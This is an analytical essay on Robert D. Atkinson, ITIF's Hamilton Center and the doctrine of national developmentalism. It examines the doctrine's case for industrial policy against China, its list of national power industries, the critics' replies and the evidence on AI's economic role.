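# Robert D. Atkinson's Hamilton Center, National Developmentalism and AI

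## What is national developmentalism, and why was the Hamilton Center set up?

National developmentalism is the doctrine that a government's main economic task is to foster industrial development, competitiveness and national power, and that some industries matter more to a country than others. Its adherents therefore favor industrial policy, meaning government action to change which industries a country has, not only how well its economy works in general. The American policy analyst Robert D. Atkinson named the doctrine with Michael Lind, who has written an economic history of the United States. Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), promotes it through a research unit, the Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy. Atkinson regards AI as one important technology among several, unlike people who see it primarily as a possible source of catastrophe.

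### Atkinson and his think tank

Atkinson holds a doctorate in city and regional planning. He worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, then ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island and became vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. In 2006 he founded ITIF in Washington. He was its president for the next twenty years and is now a senior fellow there, according to ITIF's profile, *Robert D. Atkinson*. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's gave him an advisory post.

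ITIF is a nonprofit. Its *National Economic Power Industry Series*, the web page for the Center's largest project, credits the Smith Richardson Foundation with supporting the work, which comprises 19 reports between November 2025 and November 2026. *抵抗“中国经济侵略”？* ("Resisting 'Chinese economic aggression'?"), by the critical commentator Su Kui (2026), lists Intel, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and TMSC among ITIF's wider backers, along with drug and car companies, and describes ITIF as the policy voice of American high-tech industry. Such ties are relevant because the doctrine treats large technology firms as national assets. They don't show that the doctrine is wrong, and Atkinson expects many corporations to resist parts of it.

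### Do nations compete?

*National Developmentalism* (Atkinson and Lind, 2019), published in the journal *American Affairs* in summer 2019, was the first full statement of the doctrine. Atkinson and Lind divided American politics into five schools, rather than an "open" camp and a "closed" one. Global libertarians want free trade, open borders and as little government as possible. Progressive localists distrust big companies and prefer small firms, local co-ops and substantial redistribution. National protectionists, including Donald Trump, want to preserve existing industries and jobs with tariffs. Global neoliberals, who set policy from Reagan to Obama, think free trade is almost entirely good and offer retraining to the people it hurts. Atkinson and Lind belonged to the fifth school, national developmentalism, which they admitted was not even a wing of one party.

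Much of the disagreement is about whether nations compete economically. Libertarians, localists and most neoliberals say that only firms do. Protectionists and developmentalists think countries also compete, for the kinds of production that bring high wages. Atkinson and Lind say that neoliberals and libertarians want government to act as an umpire, while developmentalists want it to act as a coach that helps domestic firms innovate and export, pays for research and protects those firms from unfair competition abroad. The developmentalists' model is the "developmental state", a term scholars first used for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the late twentieth century.

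The essay uses military power to explain why it is no longer enough for government to act as an umpire. During the Cold War, the United States let Japan and West Germany take over a good part of its manufacturing. This didn't threaten American security because both countries depended on Washington for their defense. After the Cold War, American leaders offered China a similar bargain, but China built up its own military and set out to lead in the advanced industries that Americans had assumed would stay theirs. Once a rival makes the goods, the essay argues, a government can't separate trade policy from defense policy. This argument seems to deserve more attention than the essay's sketches of its opponents, since a reader can accept the usual case for free trade and still worry about buying essential goods from a military adversary.

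National developmentalism gives big companies a special role. Under perfect competition, profits fall to roughly the cost of capital and leave little for research. A firm with some market power earns more, and the public gains if the firm spends the surplus on its next invention. Atkinson and Lind therefore object to much of American antitrust policy. Their main example is RCA, once the leader in color television. The Justice Department made RCA give its patents to American competitors for free but let it charge foreign companies, so it sold licenses to Japanese manufacturers, who went on to take the American market. Atkinson and Lind also blame antitrust officials for pressing AT&T to license the transistor, which gave Sony its start. But by their own account, the same licenses also spurred innovation at Texas Instruments and at Fairchild, the forerunner of Intel.

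### Against neoliberalism and the "neo-New Deal"

In ITIF's January 2024 report *National Developmentalism*, which shares its main title with the essay, Atkinson argued that neoliberalism was worn out and warned that the wrong doctrine was replacing it. He called this doctrine "neo-New Dealism", after Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, and saw support for it well beyond the Democratic left. His examples include Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, and the conservative Oren Cass, who wants to focus policy on jobs that can support a family. The table gives Atkinson's account of all three doctrines, two of which he opposes.

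| | Neoliberalism | Neo-New Dealism | National developmentalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of policy | Efficient markets and consumer welfare | Worker welfare and a fairer division of income | Productivity, innovation and competitiveness |
| Trade | Deep integration with everyone | Retreat from trade | More with allies that play fair, much less with China |
| Large firms | Friendly to business | Hostile; break them up | No favor by size, but large firms are key to growth |
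| Automation | Accept it, with little help for displaced workers | Resist it | Welcome it as a source of productivity |
| Redistribution | Largely ignore it | Put it first | Growth first, then more redistribution |

Atkinson thinks followers of the two older doctrines deny that countries compete and pay little attention to what firms can do. He puts firms' "dynamic capabilities" at the center, meaning their ability to enter new markets, produce well and cheaply, and keep changing what they make. Officials would ask whether every economic law or program strengthens or weakens those capabilities.

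The resulting policies mix ideas from the left and the right. Atkinson would close 70 to 80 percent of the budget shortfall with higher taxes and the rest with spending cuts, especially to benefits for the elderly. He wants higher taxes on the wealthy, a carbon tax and a tax on short-term financial trading, but much lower effective tax rates for firms that invest in research and equipment at home. He would also create an Industrial Finance Corporation and direct most new science funding to industry-led applied research. For the internet and AI, he favors light regulation aimed at specific harms.

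Atkinson caricatures his opponents in places. He says neo-New Dealers redistribute and ignore growth, yet he quotes Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, describing an agenda that includes research, infrastructure and workers' skills. He replies that most of this is redistribution under another name, and the only significant exception he grants is the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and research. He is more candid about his premises in ITIF's 2024 report, where he writes that the choice of doctrine depends on the choice of goals, and that someone who puts liberty or equality above everything else is unlikely to choose his. So the case for national developmentalism depends on already wanting American power and prosperity most.

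### The Hamilton Center

Between the essay and the 2024 report, Atkinson gained an institution, the Hamilton Center, to turn the doctrine into a program. In a February press release, *New Report Calls for Major Shift in U.S. Economic Policy* (2022), the think tank ITIF urged Washington to build support for strategically important industries into most areas of economic policy, from taxes to trade to research. ITIF announced the Center's launch on 6 June 2022, though some accounts give 2021 as the founding year. Two days after the announcement, the Center published its first index of countries' performance in advanced industries.

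At the launch, Atkinson said Washington wrongly believed that it makes little difference whether a country produces computer chips or potato chips, because trade benefits everyone. In advanced industries that compete with foreign rivals, he said, trade is closer to a tug-of-war, and China was gaining at the expense of the United States and its allies. In his view, more money for science or better patent protection would help but would not be enough. The Center's mission is to design policies that directly enable firms in America to lead in the industries it considers strategic.

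That means "picking winners", a phrase ITIF uses openly in its description of the Center. The winners are to be industries and broad categories of technology, never single firms or specific technologies. Atkinson drew a similar line in a debate summarized by INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University. He wants more federal funding for strategic industries, not a centrally run economy. His opponent, Thornhill, argued against a robust American industrial policy. The distinction between broad categories and specific technologies is less clear than it sounds. In his 2024 report, Atkinson gives lithium-ion batteries as an example of the narrow bets officials lack the expertise to make, but an official with a budget for batteries will soon have to decide which types to fund.

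Atkinson first directed the Center with his colleague Stephen Ezell. By November 2026 the director was Mina Kim, ITIF's chief economist. The first advisory board came mostly from universities and included the Harvard Business School professors Willy Shih and Rosabeth Moss Kanter. Another member was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Center's homepage, ITIF's *Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy*, still lists him on the board. Newer members include Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Brad Markell of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. ITIF has continued to publish the index. According to its *National Competitiveness* page, the 2026 edition found that China makes nearly a quarter of world output in the ten industries covered.

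### Did Hamilton's policies make America rich?

The Center is named after Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, whose *Report on Manufactures* of 1791 called on the new country to industrialize with the government's help. ITIF argues from this history that America's real economic tradition is national development, and that people who trace that tradition to Adam Smith and laissez-faire are wrong.

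In Atkinson and Lind's account, Henry Clay's "American System" combined tariffs for infant industries with federal support for canals and railroads. Army money helped the Springfield Armory develop interchangeable parts in the 1820s. Lincoln's government invested in the transcontinental railroad and in technical colleges, and a century later the Defense Department supported the computer's development. The economist Friedrich List brought the doctrine from America to Germany.

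Few historians would deny that governments did these things. But the evidence on tariffs, the best-known Hamiltonian tool, weighs against Atkinson's view that such policies made the country rich. Douglas Irwin, an economic historian at Dartmouth College, examined the period of high protection in *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America* (2001). High tariffs and fast growth did coincide, but Irwin attributed the growth more to an expanding population and capital accumulation than to rising productivity. Tariffs may have slowed capital accumulation by making imported machinery more expensive. Productivity rose fastest in sectors such as utilities and services, which tariffs could not shield because they faced no foreign competition.

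Atkinson and Lind wrote that import substitution worked well for the United States in the nineteenth century, and Irwin's findings count against that. His findings do less to weaken the rest of their case, in which they treat tariffs as one instrument among many, suited to a country that is catching up, and criticize Trump for using them now, against allies as well as China. Atkinson also draws on a later period in a 2021 essay for NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, where he credited America's success in the Cold War largely to the national innovation system it built between the 1940s and the 1960s. The effect of Pentagon contracts on the computer industry is easier to trace than the effect of tariffs on national income, but tracing it doesn't show what private firms would have done without the contracts.

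Free-market writers give the opposite account of American prosperity. In *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Scott Lincicome (2026) credits it to market-driven dynamism and innovation. He argues that Washington's growing entanglement with private companies, from steel and semiconductors to mining, threatens both. His argument concerns policy in the 2020s and does not address the nineteenth century, but it puts the burden of proof on those who favor government intervention, including Atkinson.

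### From growth to economic war

In 2019 Atkinson and Lind were hopeful. They named productivity growth as the main aim of economic policy, saw many benefits in deeper global integration, and promised that their doctrine, done right, could deliver liberty, prosperity and power together. Atkinson (2026) was much less hopeful in *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*. He judged that it was too late for America to win its economic contest with China, because China was too big and moving too fast. He thought America could still avoid losing, but only by changing policy fundamentally.

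ITIF named the new system when it released that report. Its press release, *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026), called for "national power capitalism". Two months later, ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 3* (2026) contrasted this with the "financial capitalism" of the past fifty years and proposed changing investors' incentives so that more long-term money reaches the industries that matter for national power. Part 9, published on 9 November 2026, changed the name to "national economic power capitalism". In it, Atkinson rejects market capitalism, "societal capitalism" and socialism because he thinks none of them can keep America from losing to China. The first two appear to be new names for neoliberalism and neo-New Dealism.

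The change is clearest in trade policy. The 2019 essay was about winning export markets. The 2024 report called for closer ties with allies and looser ones with China. By July 2026 ITIF was proposing binding agreements among allies to strengthen their own advanced industries and weaken China's. The government apparatus it proposes has grown as well. In the program for its *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), held in Washington that November, ITIF repeated its proposal for a quasi-public National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency and gave the War Department a central role, partly because defense is the one area of American politics where industrial policy is respectable. Another session was about how the country could repeat what it did after 1948 and mobilize without becoming a "garrison state".

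Su suspects that ITIF talks of war and casts China as an enemy so that it can press for domestic reforms that would fail in peacetime. Some evidence supports this. In 2024 Atkinson was already asking for industry-led research and training, less short-term finance and a tougher line on Chinese imports, and he justified most of these proposals by economic growth. He also says that American policy has changed course when circumstances forced it to, and gives the War of 1812 as an example. But the 2019 essay already described China as a military rival bent on leading in advanced industries, so he did not invent the threat to sell the program.

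## What makes an industry a source of national power, and does the argument hold?

A government that means to pick winners needs a test for picking them. Atkinson made the case for choosing in January 2022, in *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips*. He supplied the test in November 2025, in ITIF's *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength*, which set the framework for the Hamilton Center's largest project. His argument is a chain of five steps:

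1. The United States, together with its allies, must stay more powerful than China.
2. That power depends on strength in certain industries.
3. China is trying to dominate those industries and is capable of doing so.
4. China's gains in them are mostly American and allied losses.
5. Markets are indifferent to which industries a country has, so government must look after the ones that matter.

Atkinson accepts that existing policy would be good enough if any of the first four claims were false. Hardly anyone rejects the conclusion for every industry. He points out that Adam Smith would have put a burden on foreign goods to protect an industry needed for defense. Even a Washington Post op-ed that attacked the government's stake in Intel allowed that there was an argument for industrial policy in "strategically vital products." The dispute is over how far beyond weapons the exception should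 extend.

### From missiles to car plants

Atkinson would extend the argument a long way. *US National Power Industries Are at Risk* (2025), a companion study by Meghan Ostertag at the think tank ITIF, sorts all 970 industries at the most detailed level of the official North American classification into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Effect of losing it | Share of industries | Share of workers, 2022 |
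|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Guided missiles, tanks, ammunition | Weaker armed forces | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use | Semiconductors, displays, machine tools, drugs | Leverage for a rival; weapons makers short of parts | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| Enabling | Cars, heavy construction equipment, commercial ships | Slow loss of skills and suppliers that defense firms also use | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Nonstrategic | Furniture, toys, wind turbines, barber shops | Inconvenience | 77.7% | 90.5% |

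The first three categories make up the national power industries. These 216 industries are 22.3 percent of the total and employed 9.5 percent of American workers in 2022. The employment figure better shows how much of the economy is at stake, because industries in the classification vary widely in size.

Atkinson uses optics and displays to show why commercial goods belong on the list. If China dominated those industries, it could cripple the supply of night-vision goggles, rifle scopes and fighter cockpit displays. He includes cars because tank makers draw on the same suppliers and skills. Without a car industry, Americans could get by for years by driving their old cars longer, but tank makers would suffer. Atkinson calls this shared base an "industrial commons", a term he borrows from Willy Shih and Gary Pisano of Harvard.

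Outright dependence can also matter without any link to weapons. According to ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs China* (2026), China's near monopoly on Christmas tree tinsel gives it no power over anyone, but its strength in the active ingredients of medicines gives it power over the United States, because Americans can't go without drugs.

Atkinson relies on Correlli Barnett, a British historian who argued that specialized arms firms were only a small part of what Britain needed to rearm in the 1930s. The country was short of general engineering capacity, which Germany had in abundance. During the war, Britain depended on the United States for more than 20 kinds of machine tools that it had never been able to make. This is good evidence that a country can't sustain an arms industry without other industries to support it. But Britain got the machine tools from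 an ally, which suggests that a factory in a friendly country can be nearly as useful as one at home.

The classification combines dangers that call for different responses. Pisano and Shih put drug ingredients among the mature products that companies can make abroad without harming innovation. If the worry is a sudden cutoff, a stockpile or a second supplier in a friendly country might deal with it, at far less cost than a strategy for the whole drug industry. Neither would help with the car industry, where the worry is that skills will fade over decades. The limits of the enabling category are also unclear. If car plants count because their engineers and suppliers could help build tanks, many other manufacturers can make a similar case. Atkinson does exclude some of them, including makers of bicycles, furniture and wind turbines.

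### Why a lost industry tends to stay lost

Most industries shrink and recover with demand, but Atkinson thinks power industries differ because of their costs. A company has to spend heavily on research and equipment before it sells its first advanced chip or airliner, while each further unit costs much less to make. It therefore needs customers around the world to cover the initial expense, and profits from each generation of products to pay for the next.

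Atkinson thinks a company that loses customers tends to keep losing them, whereas in the standard account it cuts its price and wins them back. In his account, lower sales mean less research, so the company's next product arrives late or is worse than the competition. They also mean less new equipment, so its costs rise relative to its rivals'. Both problems drive away more customers, and he thinks the decline continues until the rival makes a serious mistake or the company finds a breakthrough.

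Chinese companies can start this process because they can live with returns that American investors would refuse. ITIF's example is SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, and the calculation uses a standard measure called economic value added:

economic value added = (return on invested capital − cost of capital) × invested capital

SMIC earns about 4.5 percent a year on its capital. Atkinson puts the cost of capital, the return investors require for bearing the risk, at 12 to 16 percent in the world semiconductor industry. On $10 billion of invested capital, SMIC would earn about $450 million a year, roughly $750 million less than investors would require at the lower rate and $1.15 billion less at the higher one.

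SMIC earns less than the same money could earn elsewhere, though it isn't losing money in the ordinary sense. In Atkinson's account, Chinese savers bear the cost. Beijing holds down the returns on their savings and stops them from investing abroad, so state banks can lend at low rates. Chinese prices are then too low for American competitors to recover the cost of a new factory, so they outsource production, move it overseas, or stop investing and return the cash to shareholders. Atkinson attributes this to pressure from investors rather than greed. A company that tried to match the Chinese price would lose its investors, including union pension funds, to businesses such as insurance that face no such competitor.

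I find no obvious flaw in the logic, but its size depends on the benchmark.

The same report puts the cost of capital for American companies generally at 8 to 10 percent, which would shrink the gap to between 3.5 and 5.5 points. One chipmaker also isn't representative of 216 industries. Some of Atkinson's supporting evidence is weaker. To argue that China holds wages down, he cites the chatbot Claude as his source for a correlation of 0.88 between labor costs and productivity across countries.

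Getting back into an industry is harder than staying in it. Engineers take other jobs, suppliers close, customers sign long contracts with someone else and technical knowledge becomes outdated. Atkinson reproduces a 1990 survey in which American companies rated 25 barriers to entering a market. The companies ranked established companies' cost advantages first and the need for capital second. Government subsidies to established companies came 22nd, though the survey predates China's rise as an industrial power.

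Atkinson calls it "virtually impossible" to regain a competitive position in most power industries, but his own account of COMAC, China's state-backed aircraft maker, counts against that. Boeing and Airbus had the market for large airliners to themselves, and no commercial company would have accepted a decade or more of losses to join them. China entered anyway by subsidizing COMAC heavily, inducing foreign suppliers to sell it parts and reserving Chinese orders for it. A government can evidently enter even a very difficult industry if it spends enough for long enough. The more defensible claim is that keeping an industry costs less than rebuilding it. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't justify spending without limit.

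### The price of not losing

Atkinson proposes spending about $100 billion a year, in tax incentives and direct outlays, for at least a decade. He cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that puts Chinese industrial support in 2019 at $248 billion or more, which is more than double his proposal. He doesn't think America can match China's subsidies, so he would also restrict trade. The United States and its allies would limit Chinese imports and investment, keep more technology from China, reduce their own companies' production there and contest Chinese sales in other countries. Partnerships among allies willing to do this would replace free trade agreements. Each major industry would have its own strategy.

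Atkinson acknowledges that his approach could mean higher prices for some consumer goods, tighter budgets elsewhere and lower returns for some investors. He also drops the usual promise that industrial policy will make the country richer. In his example, policy raises output and jobs by 30 percent in the manufacturing industries with the most value added per worker and cuts them by the same proportion in those with the least. GDP would rise once, by $230 billion, or about 1 percent. He wants to preserve national power even if living standards end up lower than they otherwise would be. This is harder to accept than the argument he and Lind made in 2019, which promised both prosperity and power.

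Atkinson's aim, which he restated in January 2026 in *The Case for Policy Transformation*, is "not losing." This fits awkwardly with the first step of his argument, that America and its allies need to be stronger than China in the industries that matter. In setting this aim, he expects Chinese companies to lead in many of those industries and asks only that the West keep its own capabilities. The two positions could be consistent if a country with enough capacity of its own is hard to blackmail, even for a stronger rival. But Atkinson doesn't say how much capacity is enough, and without a threshold, anyone can argue that any of the 216 industries needs more help.

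The plan also relies on allies more than he seems comfortable with. He rejects sheltering behind American tariffs because even the American market is too small to cover the fixed costs of making chips, drugs or aircraft. Allied countries would therefore have to keep their markets open to American companies and restrict Chinese ones. Yet he describes Japan and South Korea as increasingly divided in their loyalties, and the European Union as leaning toward China in the face of Trump's tariffs.

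### Do economists have an answer?

The economist Paul Krugman made the best-known case against treating countries as competitors in a 1994 essay, *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*. He argued that countries, unlike companies, can't go out of business, and that a country's living standards depend overwhelmingly on its own productivity, not on how it compares with others. Atkinson largely agrees about income. He writes in ITIF's report that, over the medium term, American growth depends on domestic productivity growth "and nothing else." But he replies that income is the wrong measure. Krugman had conceded that countries are rivals for status and power, so his objection does little to weaken an argument about power, though it would do more if Atkinson still promised that his policies would make Americans richer.

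Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank that favors free trade, makes a different objection. He and Ha Jiming, a scholar in China, call trade between the United States and China "clearly win-win" and say Chinese companies have a right to succeed in any industry, including high technology. Atkinson answers that this would be fair if China followed the rules Posen has in mind, but says China doesn't. He does grant that if China invented a cure for Alzheimer's, the whole world would benefit, even though the American drug industry would be weaker. So the claim that China's gains are America's losses holds better for an airliner order, which only one company can win, than for a new medicine.

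In *Command of Commerce*, Stephen Brooks and Ben Vagle question whether China is catching up, arguing that American companies' much larger share of global profits gives Washington a lasting advantage. Atkinson replies that Chinese companies accept low profits to gain customers, and that factories at home matter more in a war than profits earned abroad. By Brooks and Vagle's definition of high-tech industry, America had 29.5 percent of world output in 2022 and China 18.5 percent. Atkinson excludes telecommunications, professional services and information services, which reverses the ranking and puts China ahead by 27.7 percent to 20.7. Some of this correction is reasonable, since China can't cut off American phone service by halting exports. But it also removes IT services, even though Atkinson's own list of dual-use industries includes advanced software.

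Other critics doubt that China wants dominance. In 2019, more than 100 scholars and former officials signed an open letter that called fears of Beijing replacing America as global leader exaggerated. Atkinson cites Communist Party speeches and industrial plans against them, but he also has an argument that doesn't depend on knowing China's intentions. He argues that if the scholars are right, their policies will turn out adequately, but if they are wrong, America will decline into subservience, so he would rather guard against the worse outcome. This is reasonable, but the precaution has drawbacks and may even increase the danger. The letter's signers warned that trying to isolate China would weaken the Chinese who want a more tolerant society. Atkinson thinks reformers in the Party would pursue the same industrial goals more politely, which is possible but hard to establish from outside.

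### Can Washington choose well?

Even if every step of the argument so far holds, the American government may still be unable to carry out the policy. According to the Washington Post op-ed, officials would have to limit their help to strategic industries and not rescue carmakers with powerful unions. They would also have to spend the money wisely, and the companies would have to use it to become competitive, not to keep a mediocre business going. Michael Porter, the Harvard professor whose 1990 book on national competitiveness Atkinson both admires and attacks, thought that even governments with elite civil servants make erratic choices about which industries to develop.

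Atkinson replies to Porter that the alternative is worse. Porter advised companies to leave markets where they could compete only on price. A company can prosper by doing that, but a country that abandons semiconductors gives up some of its power. Porter also wrote about democracies that mostly followed the rules, and his book didn't mention China.

That explains why government should try, but not why it would succeed. Atkinson concedes that Washington has too few officials who understand technology and industry, and he thinks both the Biden and Trump administrations politicized the semiconductor subsidies. As safeguards, he suggests tax incentives and industry-led programs, which would leave officials less discretion but give more influence to the companies that stand to gain. Public choice economists, who study how private interests steer government, would see an obvious danger in that.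 Atkinson sees lobbying by large technology companies partly as an asset. He calls America fortunate to have enough of them pressing Washington for good policy, and he counts the loss of each company with a lobbying budget as another obstacle to recovery. His argument depends on distinguishing companies that defend the national interest from those that defend their subsidies, but he offers little guidance on how to do that.

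Recent research is more favorable to industrial policy than the op-ed was. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023), Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik reviewed newer studies that do more to separate a policy's effects from everything else going on at the time. They found these studies generally more positive than older ones, which had mostly looked at correlations, but stressed that results depend on the setting. Some of the best evidence comes from countries that were catching up, such as South Korea in the 1970s. Atkinson himself thinks that moving workers into more productive industries helps a poor country a lot but a rich one only modestly.

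A study of Chinese shipbuilding is closer to Atkinson's question. In *China's Industrial Policy: An Empirical Evaluation* (2019), Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur found that government support greatly increased China's share of the world market. They also found that it left the industry fragmented, with idle capacity, and that the subsidies for new shipyards were largely wasted. Atkinson could accept both findings, since he already says that China's system produces massive waste along with massive victories, and he is concerned with who ends up building the ships. But an American government, unlike Beijing, would have to answer to voters for waste on that scale.

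The early American evidence is not encouraging either. ITIF's *Declining Manufacturing Births Contribute to US Manufacturing Woes* (2026) disputes the claim that industrial policy has already revived American manufacturing, and calls the decline in start-ups in dual-use and enabling industries particularly troubling. A supporter can say that Washington has not yet tried anything like Atkinson's program, which would have a larger budget and choose industries more strictly, but a skeptic can reply that the same Congress and agencies would have to run it.

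## Where do AI and advanced computing fit among these industries?

Atkinson sees AI both as an industry that America must keep strong against China, like aircraft or drugs, and as a general-purpose technology that can raise productivity across the economy, as electricity did. A country could do well at making AI but badly at using it, or the reverse, and Atkinson worries about both problems.

### An industry without a code

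ITIF's November 2025 framework lists AI systems among the national power industries, alongside semiconductors, robotics and telecommunications equipment. The framework rests on the official North American industry classification, which has separate codes for making semiconductors, making computers, publishing software and hosting data, but none for AI models. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI therefore falls under a broader heading. The American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, which came out of a 2024 seminar there, says more generally that AI is neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry.

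Semiconductors are the clearest case, and ITIF counts them as dual-use. In ITIF's companion study, Ostertag warns that if a Chinese invasion cut off Taiwan's chips, Americans would have to stop building data centers, cars, and machinery. Atkinson's dual-use list also includes advanced software. But Ostertag measures the power industries' performance using Census manufacturing data from 2007 to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data cover chips and computers but not AI models. AI's place on the list therefore depends on Atkinson's judgment about leverage and weapons, and ITIF's statistics provide little evidence for or against it.

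Atkinson also thinks the country needs leading chipmakers headquartered in the United States, even if a company like Intel could earn more by only designing chips. By that standard, Nvidia's success solves only part of the problem, because Nvidia designs AI chips but relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, and President Trump was due to attend a ceremony there in December 2026, according to Stanton's *TSMC Groundbreaking*. The new plants would keep working if a war closed the Taiwan Strait, but a foreign company would still own them.

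### What one extra point of growth would do

On 16 April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power. In comments that ITIF published, Atkinson told them that AI could help end a decade of weak productivity growth. If productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than the baseline, he said, American GDP would be 22 percent larger by 2045, and the annual federal deficit would be $640 billion smaller.

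The 22 percent is simple compounding over the 20 years from 2025:

1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, the exact figure is 21.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that people work as many hours as they would have without AI. It shows the value of a percentage point of growth but doesn't predict whether AI will produce it.

This is far more than the one-time gain of about 1 percent of GDP that Atkinson expects from shifting manufacturing toward high-value products. With AI, he can again argue that his strategy would bring prosperity as well as power. But the 22 percent would come from using AI, which a country can do even if someone else developed it. The growth argument therefore supports adopting AI, but Atkinson needs his separate argument about power to show that America must also lead the industry.

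One point is a moderate assumption compared with published estimates. *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy* (2026), from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, cites Goldman Sachs economists who expect widespread adoption to add 0.3 to 3.0 points a year over a decade, with a midpoint of 1.5. That range implies an economy 3 to 34 percent larger after ten years. The Center also found that countries where more firms use AI produce more per hour worked. This is weak evidence that AI use raises output, since rich and productive countries tend to adopt any new technology early.

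The extra point had yet to show up in American statistics by late 2026. Pethokoukis (2026), who still expects the gains to come, reports in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* that a Federal Reserve paper concluded AI was playing little if any role in the recent rise in productivity growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more skeptical about the rise itself, because the apparent technology boom disappeared once its analysts adjusted for working hours and for how intensively firms were using their existing capacity. The analysts also see nothing now like the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, when output grew by about 5 percent a year. Electricity and computers also took a long time to raise productivity, so a slow start is weak evidence against a projection that runs to 2045.

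### Is China winning?

Atkinson told the subcommittees that a Chinese victory in AI would have two consequences. China would gain economic leverage over the United States, and its military would probably have superior weapons. He didn't say that China was winning. He gave a mixed score:

| Measure | Who leads, in Atkinson's account |
|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | United States, 50 to 30 |
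| Research papers, citations and patents granted | China |
| High-impact patents | United States |
| AI patents per person | South Korea |
| The "AI of Things" (AI built into devices) | China |

China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers also rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024.

A count of notable models is a poor measure of how good they are or how many people can use them. An expert whom the Harvard Kennedy School interviewed thought that American policy, which includes export controls on advanced chips, had slowed innovation at the leading Chinese labs developing large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other directions, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

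China is stronger in hardware that connects AI to the physical world. The Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) compares the two countries layer by layer, from raw materials to finished machines. It finds China well placed to become the default supplier of infrastructure for "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, particularly in developing countries that want to industrialize. China also dominates magnets and batteries, which those machines need.

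This evidence supports Atkinson's remark about the AI of Things better than it supports the claim that China is about to overtake America in the most capable models. One of his two dangers, Chinese leverage, is smaller with downloadable models than with a monopoly on magnets, because a customer can keep running a downloaded model after relations with Beijing break down, while a robot maker has to keep buying magnets. The other danger, superior weapons, is harder to judge from counts of models, because a good model is of limited use to an army that can't build enough drones to put it in.

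### Why AI alone won't do

Atkinson resists the idea that AI should come before everything else because of the factories that make drones. In the 2025 framework, he criticizes a group he calls "innovationists", who accept that China is a serious rival but trust American inventiveness to deal with it. They would fund science, cut regulation, admit more skilled immigrants and let older industries go. As he paraphrases them, they see no reason to fight over solar panels or electric cars when America can dominate AI and quantum computing.

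Atkinson replies that Americans have often invented a product and then lost its production, as with televisions, solar panels and batteries. Modern weapons also use more and more commercial technology, so a country that kept only its defense plants would pay a lot for its weapons. When factories close, the country also loses suppliers and skills, which makes the next invention harder. And China is pursuing the new industries along with the old ones. Atkinson names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek in AI, and sees Chinese companies competing or leading in robotics, biotechnology and commercial space.

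The last reply is hard for the innovationists to answer, because their plan only works if America stays ahead in the new industries. The claim about skills is weaker, because the United States lost its television, solar panel and battery industries and still produced the leading AI companies. Atkinson could correctly answer that those companies depend on chips from Taiwan, but that would mean the losses have reduced America's independence more than its ability to invent.

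Atkinson returned to the subject in his newsletter, *In the Arena*, on 22 October 2026, arguing that "The Semiconductor and Data Center Boom Does Not Make a Manufacturing Rebound". He wrote that AI investment was booming while manufacturing output stood still, and called for industrial policy to restore manufacturing and reduce dependence on China. In "AI, AI, AI... Yes, But America Focus on Other Advanced Industries, Too", published on 20 November, he argued that AI is important but that America also needs other advanced industries and emerging technologies to compete with China.

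Like Atkinson, Simon Johnson and Elisabeth Reynolds of MIT argued in Bloomberg in June 2026 that the US could "win AI" and still lose the technology race. They recommend research on critical minerals, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing and drones, according to MIT News' *How the US Could 'Win AI' But Lose the Tech Race*.

The output figures mostly support his view. GlobeSt's *Companies Talk Up New Plants While Cutting Back on Factory Spending* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve index of manufacturing production, set at 100 for 2017, that stood at 102 in September 2018 and 98.7 in April 2026. Output thus stagnated over nearly eight years, although the index had risen by about 3.5 percent since October 2024. By December, as the economist Scott Laing told Stanton, factory employment was back to its January 2025 level, but output was only modestly higher and spending on new factories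 had fallen by about 20 percent in a year.

Data centers create some factory work. The Economic Innovation Group's *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline* reports that Nvidia and the glassmaker Corning are opening three fiber-optic cable plants together. Data centers ordered more electrical equipment from GE Vernova in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But the benefits haven't spread far. Brown (2026), in *U.S. manufacturing's rebound is lopsided*, found that traditional producers were struggling while the investment boom in AI and energy helped advanced manufacturers. Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026), in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom*, concluded that AI had not yet changed investment across the wider industrial economy.

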